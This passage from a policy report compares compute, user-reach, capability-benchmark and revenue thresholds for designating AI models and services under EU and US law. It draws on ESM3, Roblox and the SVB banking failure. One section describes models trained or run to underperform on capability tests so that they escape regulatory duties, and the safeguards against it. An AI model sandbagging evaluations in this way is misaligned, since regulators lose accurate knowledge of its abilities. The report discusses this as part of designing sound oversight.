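| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

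The totals are cumulative and are not counts of designated models. Some of these models will never go on sale in the EU, and image or video generators may not count as general-purpose models. On the other hand, the medians are probably too low because Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, and the forecast excludes modified models.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023 and found that every observed total fell within the predicted range. This is weaker evidence for the forecast than the considerable evidence they claim, because they had used the same years to build the model. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 models to 2,007, which gives a sense of how uncertain such projections are.

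The Code of Practice, the voluntary EU code for showing compliance with the AI Act, was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Fifteen providers could account for 165 models by the end of 2028 if they released an average of 11 each. But a large increase in models would strain the AI Office, because each new model needs its own testing even though a company can reuse its procedures.

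The assumption about providers may not last either. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training costs about $7 million. That is a small sum for the leading developers, and many other companies could afford it. Computing also gets cheaper every year.

### Proposals to raise it

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that, by mid-2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, and it can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act.

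Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure that some US state laws use. They argue that the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and more models than a regulator can examine properly. In April 2025, the change would have cut the number of models above the threshold from about 30 to two. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, it would cut the number at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, fairly close to the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want examined.

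A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have been too high in early 2025 to cover the leading group of models, but it makes more sense at the end of 2026. Llama 3.1 405B would no longer fall under the presumption, and a distilled student model could use ten times as much compute as now without reaching the threshold. As of April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to any change, although the rules for general-purpose models were due to become enforceable that August.

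## Could a threshold use reach, capability or company size instead?

Raising or lowering the compute threshold changes how many models it covers, but it still leaves out a modest model with a very large number of users and a small model with one dangerous capability. Researchers have proposed counting a model's users or testing its capabilities instead, and some US states also consider the developer's revenue. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider a model's use and capabilities when it designates the model by individual decision.

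### The criteria in Annex XIII

When the Commission considers designating a model below 10^25 FLOP, it must take into account the seven criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- the training compute, or related measures such as the cost, time or energy of training;
- the types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each type;
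- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- the model's impact on the EU market due to its reach, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end-users.

Only the criterion on business users comes with a number, 10,000, and passing it does not settle the model's status. Recital 111, in the European Commission's online text of the act, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The presumption also depends on whether the model "has been made available" to the businesses, so a model in a large cloud company's catalogue could arguably pass 10,000 with few actual users. The annex gives no figure for end-users, so a developer cannot tell whether it would take one million or fifty million to matter.

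Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer whose model is designated in this way can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give detailed new reasons that have arisen since then.

### Counting the people who use a model

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose a fuller way to measure reach. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, in the same series as Erben and colleagues' study of compute. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who only reads an article the model wrote, because counting such readers would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model.

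Any organisation that gives users access to a model would report, whether or not it developed the model. This includes cloud companies that host other developers' models and employers that run one for their staff. Each month, they would report three figures for each model:

- registered users of a chatbot or other interface who sent more than a set number of requests;
- internet addresses from which unregistered users sent more than that number;
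- users who sent more than that number through a programming interface.

Suppose 300 small companies build the same model into their products, and each product has 20,000 users in the EU. The cloud company hosting the model sees only 300 customers. If the 300 companies also report their users, the total is about 6 million people. The DSA counts users separately for each service, so its method would not produce this total.

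A regulator would have to set two levels. The first would be the total number of users across an organisation's models above which it must report. Röttger and colleagues expect this level to be in the thousands, which would bring in hundreds of organisations. The regulator could adjust it to cover about 90% of all use, or the 100 largest providers. The second level, at which reach counts towards systemic-risk status, would be much higher, probably millions of users for a single model. Because there is little public information on how many users each model has, the researchers suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing either level.

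The regulator would also choose how many requests make someone a user. Röttger and colleagues want the minimum to be more than one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. They reject public measures such as downloads and news coverage, which show popularity rather than use in the EU. They also reject surveys, since few people know which version of a model they are using.

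The proposed user count would include a person three times if they used one model through three apps, and a regulator that receives only totals could not correct for this. The study predicts that the effect will be negligible but has no data to show it. Counting each version of a model separately is a bigger problem, because a developer with 100 million users could divide them among enough versions that none had more than 10 million. The study also leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require these reports.

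### Why some risks grow with use

Röttger and colleagues focus mainly on bias, a model's tendency to select or frame information in a particular way. Their examples include a political slant, gender stereotypes in creative writing, a tilt towards American cultural norms and misleading answers about climate change. The effect on one person may be slight, but a popular model has the same effect on many people at once.

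Suppose a chatbot's slant on a referendum changes the vote of one user in 500. With 10 million users, it changes 20,000 votes, all in the same direction. If those users were spread across fifty models with unrelated slants, many of the changes would cancel out.

Röttger and colleagues think that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that its harms are "almost certainly materialising right now" through ordinary use. These harms do not require an advanced model, so reach is a better measure than compute for many election risks.

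A reach criterion fits less well with the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues read that definition as excluding a bias that older models have to the same degree. A developer designated because of its model's reach could therefore argue that its new duties do not cover the harm that led to designation. Röttger and colleagues point instead to Recital 110, which states that systemic risks increase with reach. They found that the third draft of the Code of Practice treated risks to democratic processes as secondary, though most of its duties were general enough to cover bias. They also acknowledge that a reach criterion could draw attention away from frontier models and stretch the regulator's staff.

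### Testing capability directly

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) would test what a model can do instead of inferring it from compute. Their method combines the model's scores on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number and compares that number with the score of a chosen reference model. The study, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, is also part of the Joint Research Centre series.

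Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. The study treats this combination as a measure of general capability. The steps are as follows:

1. Run a wide range of models on the same benchmarks.
2. Put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by its spread.
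3. Calculate the weights of the first principal component.
4. Apply those weights to a new model's scores, and compare the result with the reference model's.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions; GPQA-diamond, very hard questions; MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a mathematics test; and HumanEval, programming tasks. Each result was written as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the weights were 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. A model's combined score is the weighted sum of its four results, minus 5.25.

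OpenAI's GPT-4o is the reference model here, only as an illustration. It scored 0.99, so any model scoring at least that high would count as having high-impact capabilities. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
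| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU's compute threshold but would fall below this capability threshold. Qwen2.5-72B would exceed the capability threshold but is probably below the compute threshold, because a model with 72 billion parameters needs about 23 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, far more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. A capability test can therefore detect gains from better data and algorithms that a compute threshold misses.

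DeepSeek-R1's score is wrong because the model kept running out of tokens before answering. According to the study, the data contain other failures too. A regulator that relied on this run would have exempted one of the strongest models in the group.

The overall ranking changed little when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark. Agreement with the original ranking stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. But a regulator cares most about models near the threshold, where a small difference in score can decide whether a model passes. Mistral Large would have passed with an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

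For actual use, the study suggests adding two benchmarks that test whether a model can carry out longer software and machine-learning tasks. To save money, a developer would start with MMLU-Pro and stop if the model scored below 65%. The next stage would use GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative minimum scores of 40% and 45%. The developer would run the full set of benchmarks only on models that passed both stages.

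Every six months, the regulator would review the benchmarks, the reference score and the test instructions. It would drop a benchmark once the three best models came within one percentage point of the maximum. It would also raise the reference score as the most advanced models improved, so older models would lose their status. GPT-4o was already dated as a reference model when the study came out, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic for July 2025. Choosing the reference model remains a policy decision that can't be settled statistically, much like choosing a compute figure.

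### Preventing deliberate underperformance

A developer that wants to avoid extra duties has a reason to do badly on the test. It could train the model to fail certain questions, or run it in a way that hides its ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- The regulator would prescribe how to run each test, including the prompting method and the number of runs.
- Developers could not train on the test questions, either to raise or to lower a score. Statistical checks and whistleblowers could expose those that did.
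- The regulator could keep some questions secret.
- If the regulator got a substantially better result with the developer's stated method, its result would prevail.

They also expect developers to protect their reputations, since customers judge models by these benchmarks. This safeguard is limited because a company can advertise a score from an elaborate setup and report a lower one to the regulator. The secret questions and the regulator's own runs look more dependable, but the AI Office would need the staff and access to test models itself.

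### Adding safety benchmarks

A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to its danger. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes pairing the capability score with tests for specific harms. These tests would cover help with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model.

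All general-purpose models would undergo fairly cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above a set level, showed a warning sign or were meant for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis would then undergo more expensive tests for particular harms. A persuasive chatbot could therefore draw scrutiny before an election even if its general capability score was ordinary.

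The proposal is not clear about how the two results should combine. Vanschoren refers to a "combination" of high capability and demonstrated harmful tendencies. If designation required both, it would miss less capable but dangerous models, and catching those is a main reason for adding safety tests. The proposal makes more sense if either result can be enough.

Capability tests are not yet ready to serve as a legal threshold. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity benchmarks as fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. One manipulation test measures whether an AI system can talk another AI system into sending it money, which is weak evidence of its effect on voters. AI Luminate, a broader benchmark, covers 12 types of hazard, and many models fail on more than 10% of its prompts. Such results can help a regulator decide what to investigate, but a model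 that passes could still be dangerous in a way nobody has tested.

### Company size in US state laws

Three US states base their thresholds on the developer's size as well as its model. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

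The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Later amendments replaced this spending test with a revenue test of $500 million, as in California. Illinois' SB 315 also combines compute with revenue.

These laws use a compute threshold to identify companies working on the most advanced models, so a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue and a small chatbot is not covered. They also use a revenue threshold to exempt companies that may struggle to pay for compliance staff and outside experts. Affiliates' revenue is included so that a large group can't avoid the rules by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

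Revenue is easy to check, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and have no sales. California would classify it as a frontier developer, but not a large one, even if its model matched those of the biggest companies. Röttger and colleagues reject revenue and staff numbers as a basis for reach reporting because a small company can serve many users. A revenue test is easier to defend for deciding which companies can afford a duty than for deciding which models need one.

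### ESM3, a model below the threshold

ESM3 is a biology model that designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest of ESM3's three versions has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is about a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's.

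In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the Commission should designate ESM3 anyway. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and not backed by experiments, and that other researchers doubt current biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

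Before the Commission can apply Annex XIII, it must establish that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. The act requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 does several tasks, but all of them concern proteins. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 neither reads nor writes human language, and the guidelines' examples of models that are not general-purpose include models of physical systems.

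Annex XIII nevertheless mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. Qureshi and colleagues infer that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. They are probably right, but this does not show that lawmakers meant to cover models that handle only biological sequences. A chatbot that can also analyse proteins would fit both the annex and the guidelines.

If ESM3 did qualify as general-purpose, the annex would give the Commission some grounds for designating it. The largest version is big, works with biological sequences and was state of the art in protein design. Its training compute counts against designation, and a designation based on reach would need user figures.

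The case also depends on which version the Commission considers. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the small open version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free for anyone to download. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but Hayes and colleagues report that figure for the largest version. By the usual formula, one pass through the 771 billion training tokens would take the small version about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would need around 15 passes to reach even the 10^23 FLOP in the guidelines. Its developer also removed virus data and some proteins from dangerous organisms before training, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. The case for advanced capabilities is stronger for the largest version, but users can reach it only through the developer's interface, which has safety filters.

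Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies, which the EU could combine. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 now, or revise its guidelines to include models that do many tasks within one field. Lawmakers could amend the act to allow the designation of models that aren't general-purpose, or they could regulate biological models through export controls and biotechnology law. Qureshi and colleagues prefer designating ESM3 and revising the guidelines together. Revising the guidelines first seems safer, since a developer could otherwise cite the current ones against the Commission in court.

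The alternative thresholds would do no better than compute for ESM3, a biological model. It cannot answer the English questions in Hobbhahn and colleagues' benchmarks, and a specialist tool is unlikely to have millions of users. A safety test built for biological models might identify the risk, but the Commission would still have to show that ESM3 is general-purpose.

### Has the Commission used this power?

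A claim that the European Commission designated a model by individual decision in May 2026 remains unconfirmed. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. The Commission's page on that article, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, names no designated model, but the page mainly reproduces the legal text, so this doesn't rule out a decision.

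The scientific panel, whose alerts can prompt a designation, has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 29 August. Some of the requests concern safety, security and outside evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients.

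## How should a regulator choose and maintain a threshold?

A threshold can place heavy duties on a system that poses little risk, or miss a system that poses a lot. Moving the threshold usually reduces one error and increases the other, so a regulator has to decide how serious each error is.

A company must spend money and staff time on extra duties and may have to make complex technical changes, as Peers notes in summarising the Amazon judgment. Designating a harmless service also takes up the time of the regulator's staff, who must read its reports. Failing to designate a dangerous system allows the harm that the duties would have prevented, which is usually only part of the harm the system does.

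### An illustrative calculation

Suppose there are 100 AI systems, of which ten pose a serious risk, and the regulator does not know which ten. It can only measure something related to risk. Low-risk systems score 40 on average and high-risk systems score 60, with the scores in each group following a bell curve. An unnecessary designation costs 1 unit and a missed high-risk system costs 9. For any cut-off:

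expected cost = (1 × low-risk systems above it) + (9 × high-risk systems below it)

The cut-off with the lowest expected cost is:

best cut-off = 50 + (spread² ÷ 20) × ln[(90 × cost of an unnecessary designation) ÷ (10 × cost of a miss)]

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores in each group, and it is larger for noisier measures. The 20 is the gap between the two averages. These numbers and the results below are illustrative.

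| Cost of a miss | Spread | Best cut-off | Low-risk systems designated (of 90) | High-risk systems missed (of 10) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 50 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 28.6 |
| 36 | 10 | 43 | 34.1 | 0.5 | 50.4 |
| 9 | 20 | 50 | 27.8 | 3.1 | 55.5 |
| 36 | 20 | 22 | 73.1 | 0.3 | 83.8 |

If missing a dangerous system is four times as harmful, the best cut-off falls from 50 to 43. The regulator then designates about 20 more low-risk systems to catch one more dangerous one. If unnecessary designations are four times as harmful instead, the cut-off rises to 57.

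If a miss is given a weight of 9, the two kinds of error matter equally overall, so noise alone does not move the best cut-off in this example, though it nearly doubles the expected loss. When misses are given a higher weight, noise lowers the best cut-off to 22, and the regulator designates about 83 of the 100 systems. At that point the threshold barely separates the systems, and the regulator would do better to look for another measure.

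Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise regulators and developers to include a margin of safety and to "err on the side of safety" when data are limited. They are writing about the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, but their advice also makes sense for designation if missing a risky system does much more harm than imposing an unnecessary duty. If the threshold relies on a poor measure of risk, though, a safety margin brings in many harmless systems.

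A low threshold does little harm if crossing it only obliges a developer to notify the regulator and run some tests. The regulator can make the more expensive duties depend on the test results.

### What makes a good measure

A good measure should track the harm that the duties are supposed to reduce, and be available early enough for the regulator to act. It should also be verifiable, hard to manipulate and still meaningful as technology changes. The table compares four candidate measures.

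| Test | Users | Training compute | Capability | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the harm | Well for harms that grow with use, badly for rare and severe misuse | Fairly well for dangers that need an advanced model, badly for everyday errors | Well for the abilities tested, badly for others | Badly |
| Available early | No, only after launch | Yes, shortly before the main training run | After training, but before release | No, only after sales |
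| Can be verified | Partly, because the provider holds the data | Partly, because large runs are hard to hide but small omissions are not | Yes, if the regulator can run the tests | Yes, from accounts |
| Hard to manipulate | Partly, because counting methods differ | Partly, because distillation lowers the total | Only with secret questions and independent tests | Mostly, if affiliates count |
| Stays meaningful | Mostly | No, without revision | Only with new tests and reference models | Mostly, apart from inflation |

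None of the four passes every test. A capability test comes closest to measuring a dangerous ability, but it needs the most upkeep.

The way a company counts its users can change the total more than any real change in its audience. heise online's *Digital Services Act* reports that XVideos, a pornography site, declared 150 million monthly EU users in 2023, 84 million in August 2024 and 31 million in February 2025. Its operator said it had first published its highest estimate, then found a way to avoid counting people several times when they used private browsing. The first figure is 3.3 times the threshold for designation, and the last is 0.7 times. The European Commission still lists the site at 160 million.

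A common method for counting users would help, but the Commission has to adopt it in the correct legal form. According to Digital Watch's *CJEU annuls DSA fees for Meta and TikTok*, the General Court annulled the 2023 supervisory fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had set the counting method in implementing decisions instead of the required delegated act. The Commission has appealed. The judgment concerns fees, but a single method set out in a delegated act could also be used for designation.

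### Four cases

ChatGPT is easier to classify than Roblox or ESM3. Roblox, a platform where users build and play games, is barely over the threshold in the Digital Services Act (DSA). ESM3, a protein-design model, is specialised and was trained with relatively little compute.

The fourth case is hypothetical. A developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Thousands of companies run it on their own servers, and nobody counts their users.

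| Trigger | ChatGPT | Roblox | ESM3 | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million users of one service | Caught | Caught, narrowly | Missed | Missed |
| 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Caught, through its models | Does not apply | Missed | Missed |
| General capability benchmarks | Probably caught, through its models | Do not apply | Missed | Caught only if it matches the reference model |
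| Reach across all products | Caught | Does not apply | Missed | Probably undercounted |
| $500 million in revenue | Caught | Caught | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner |

ChatGPT would probably meet all of the triggers, though the user count applies to the service and the compute and capability triggers apply to the models behind it.

Triggers designed for models cannot be applied to Roblox, which was designated because of its large audience. Roblox reported 48 million EU users for the six months to 13 February 2026, and the Commission's register now lists 46.6 million. The company warns that changes in its methods may make its figures hard to compare across periods. A similar platform with 44 million users would pose almost the same risk but have none of the extra duties. A law could phase in these duties by requiring a risk assessment at 30 million users and an audit at 45 million,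 but the rules would be more complicated.

ESM3 falls outside every test based on the model itself. Raman and colleagues add that smaller specialised tools may increase the risks of general models when people use them together. Someone might use a chatbot to plan an experiment and a biology model to design the protein. Testing each product separately would not reveal what that person could do with both.

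For the open-weight model, counting reach is better than counting the users of a single product, but it still depends on reports from organisations. The method that Röttger and colleagues propose would miss someone running a copy at home, or a small firm below the reporting level. The AI Act's presumption based on 10,000 registered business users has a similar weakness, because a company may not have to register with anyone to download a free model. A capability test is more practical, since the regulator can download the model and run the test itself. But if the model is only average in capability but very widely used, every automatic trigger may miss it.

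To cover all four cases, a law would need one trigger for services, another for models, and a power to designate the exceptions individually. The EU has all three, although its designation power may not cover ESM3 because ESM3 is probably not a general-purpose model.

### One test or several?

Suppose two tests each catch 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 20% of safe ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, designating every system that either test flags catches 96% of the dangerous ones but also 36% of the safe ones. Designating only the systems that both tests flag reduces these shares to 64% and 4%. Compute and general capability tend to rise together, so combining them changes the results less than in this example. The number of users is less closely related to compute.

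California's heaviest duties apply only when both the compute test and the revenue test are met. A regulator faces the same trade-off when it uses a simple first test to decide which systems take a more demanding second one. The second test can correct an unnecessary referral, but it is never applied to a system that the first test missed, so the first cut-off should be low.

### Automatic or rebuttable?

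Under the DSA, a company can contest designation by disputing its user count, but not by arguing that its service is safe. When Amazon proposed less burdensome alternatives, the General Court answered that other ways of designating services were not necessarily more proportionate. An automatic rule is quick and treats companies alike, but it leaves some unnecessary designations in place.

Presumptions that a company can rebut, like the one in the AI Act, allow for correction but take longer. A case under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers the market power of large platforms, suggests how long. In September 2023 the Commission found that Meta met the act's numerical thresholds and that its objections did not obviously call the resulting presumptions into question, according to Society for Computers and Law's *General Court annuls decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper for Marketplace*.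 On 3 June 2026, two years and nine months later, the General Court annulled the decision for Marketplace, Meta's service for buying and selling goods, but not for its Messenger app, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace* (2026).

A newer AI model could replace the one under review before such a delay ends. A workable compromise would be to apply basic reporting and testing duties at once, let the developer contest the rest, and set a deadline for the regulator to respond.

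### What should count as one service?

A provider might run the same assistant under three brands with 20 million EU users each. No brand would reach a 45 million threshold on its own, but together they would have up to 60 million users, depending on how many people use more than one. A rule against splitting could combine the user counts of services that belong to the same company group and share a function or an underlying model. It should count each person only once where the data allow.

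Counting all of a company's services together would go too far. A group with a map app, a shopping site and a small chatbot could then face duties for the chatbot because of its map app. The boundary between services will be open to dispute. The Commission treated Meta's Facebook, Messenger and Marketplace as distinct services.

### The $50 billion line in US banking

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created stricter supervision for large US banks (Labonte, 2023, *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*). The threshold was $50 billion in assets. According to bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*, banks above the threshold had to run monthly stress tests of their liquidity, which is their ability to pay out cash when customers want it. All but the largest also had to meet about 70% of the full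 liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it might have to pay out.

In 2018 Congress released banks with less than $100 billion in assets from the stricter regime, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve eased the rules for many larger banks. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023, had grown from just over $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to about $210 billion at the end of 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. It had also invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

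The Federal Reserve's review (2023), published that April, found that SVB's board and managers had failed to manage its risks, and that supervisors had neither fully understood its weaknesses nor done enough about those they found. The Federal Reserve also blamed the looser rules. Had the rules not been loosened, it reported, SVB's parent company would have faced full liquidity requirements, higher capital requirements and earlier stress tests by supervisors. According to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review said that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made it more resilient.

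According to the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics (2023), the review found that SVB would have had significant shortfalls in liquidity and capital under the old rules. But its liquidity coverage ratio would not have fallen into the high-risk range because of how the rule treated uninsured deposits. Even a bank covered by the old rules could therefore have looked safer than it was.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general gave the 2018 change a smaller role. According to Davis Polk, a law firm that compared the two reports, the inspector general found that the change weakened supervision only while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Examiners spent fewer hours on the bank between 2018 and 2020, even as it grew. Staff believed they should supervise it like a smaller bank, and they followed guidance on hours designed for community banks.

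Davis Polk argues that returning to stricter rules for all banks above $100 billion would be a serious mistake, because it would raise costs without preventing similar failures and would push mid-sized banks to grow so that they could afford to comply. A group led by Sheila Bair, a former head of the US deposit insurer, likewise said that supervisors should not have needed enhanced standards to spot such basic mismanagement. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* attributes the failures more to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises than to the 2018 law.

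The Federal Reserve's case is weaker for the period after SVB passed $100 billion, when the bank had a larger supervisory team and still failed. Its staff also wrote the review in under seven weeks and, as the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges, with the benefit of hindsight. But the inspector general's narrower finding matters because the bank was growing rapidly in those years and its problems could have been found earlier. The evidence supports the claim that the higher threshold delayed scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the old threshold would have prevented the bank's failure.

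The Federal Reserve measured a bank's size by its average assets over four quarters, which added to the delay. SVB moved to the unit for large banks only in the second quarter of 2021, when that average passed $100 billion. A bank with $70 billion, $90 billion, $110 billion and $130 billion in successive quarters already has $130 billion when its average reaches $100 billion. The inspector general found that supervisors had no plan to prepare SVB for the move and did not begin to staff its new team fully until the move happened.

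AI services can grow faster than Silicon Valley Bank did. ChatGPT's search feature nearly tripled its EU users from one six-month period to the next. A regulator could avoid starting late by preparing once a service reaches two-thirds of the threshold. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets the threshold at 45 million users, that would be 30 million. The Commission would then have started examining in spring 2025 whether ChatGPT was a search engine, before the feature passed the threshold.

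### When to change the number

With a fixed number, companies know whether they are covered, but the number can go out of date. The DSA partly avoids this by linking its number to the EU's population. A purely relative standard, such as the AI Act's "most advanced" models, follows the technology, but Hacker and colleagues point out that if progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced. They mention release dates as one possible criterion for assigning extra duties. A regulator could use release dates to set a number for each year's new models and let older models keep their status until it has reviewed them, so that a competitor's launch would not end an older model's duties.

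A regulator can also use the two-error calculation to test a proposal to raise a threshold. Raising the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would release about 53 models from the presumption, on the median forecast for the end of 2026. If a miss is 36 times as harmful as an unnecessary designation, as in half of the illustrative results, the change prevents more harm than it causes only if at most one of those 53 models poses a serious risk. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the limit is five models. Nobody has measured the real ratio, but stating an assumed one would make the disagreement clearer.

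The regulator also needs evidence about systems on both sides of the threshold. If it examines only designated systems, it will learn about unnecessary duties but not about the dangers it has missed, so its reviews will tend to favour a higher threshold. It could correct this by testing a sample of systems just below the threshold each year and checking whether undesignated systems were involved in serious incidents.

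### When a system should lose its status

Without the DSA's one-year waiting period, a service close to the threshold could gain and lose its duties every six months. When Stripchat asked the Commission to end its designation, the Commission first checked Stripchat's numbers, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA*.

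If Roblox's count fell by another 1.4 million in each six-month period, it would drop to 45.2 million and then 43.8 million. The company would still have to wait a full year after falling below the threshold, and would keep its extra duties for four months after the Commission's decision. That delay is reasonable for the sake of stability when the count is accurate, but it is harder to justify if the original count was wrong, as Stripchat now claims. *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that the company has cited new user data in asking judges to annul its original designation, even though that status has already ended.

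A waiting period makes little sense for training compute, because the total never falls. A designation based on compute needs to end some other way, such as through a higher threshold or evidence that the model no longer adds much risk compared with other available models. Withdrawing a model from sale could also justify ending its designation, but this would have less effect for an open-weight model, because after the developer stops offering the files, other people can keep using and modifying the copies they have downloaded.

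## What risks must a designated service assess and reduce?

From January 2027, OpenAI must work out how ChatGPT could cause the harms listed in Article 34 of the DSA, and reduce those risks under Article 35. The Commission has already enforced both articles against online shops and social networks. Those cases give some evidence of how it interprets the articles, but none yet involves a standalone chatbot.

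### The yearly assessment

Both articles deal with how a service works, as PPC Land explains, and leave individual posts to ordinary moderation. For example, a chatbot that tells users where to buy an illegal weapon whenever they present the request as fiction has a design fault that belongs in the assessment, while a single such answer is a moderation problem.

The four categories of risk in Article 34 were written for platforms, but they apply fairly easily to a chatbot. The examples here are illustrative.

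| Category | What could go wrong with a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Illegal content | It makes a sexual image of a real person, or links to a shop selling fake medicine |
| Fundamental rights | Its search answers favour a few large publishers, and smaller news sites lose readers |
| Civic discourse, elections and public security | It gives wrong voting instructions, or helps someone plan an attack |
| Gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being | A teenager comes to depend on it for emotional support |

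A service could plausibly help an attacker. *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* (Kaun, 2026) describes a 16-year-old Finnish boy who stabbed three classmates in May 2025, reportedly after using ChatGPT to plan the attack.

A provider must consider five possible causes of risk: recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising, and data practices. ChatGPT selects which sources to show and suggests what to ask next, which is close to what a recommender system does, although ChatGPT has no feed. Its moderation includes training the model to refuse some requests. Its data practices include the information it keeps about a user from earlier conversations.

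The assessment must also cover deliberate manipulation and differences between countries and languages. Someone could publish hundreds of web pages repeating a false claim so that the search function retrieves it. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Maltese, which an average score for the whole EU would hide.

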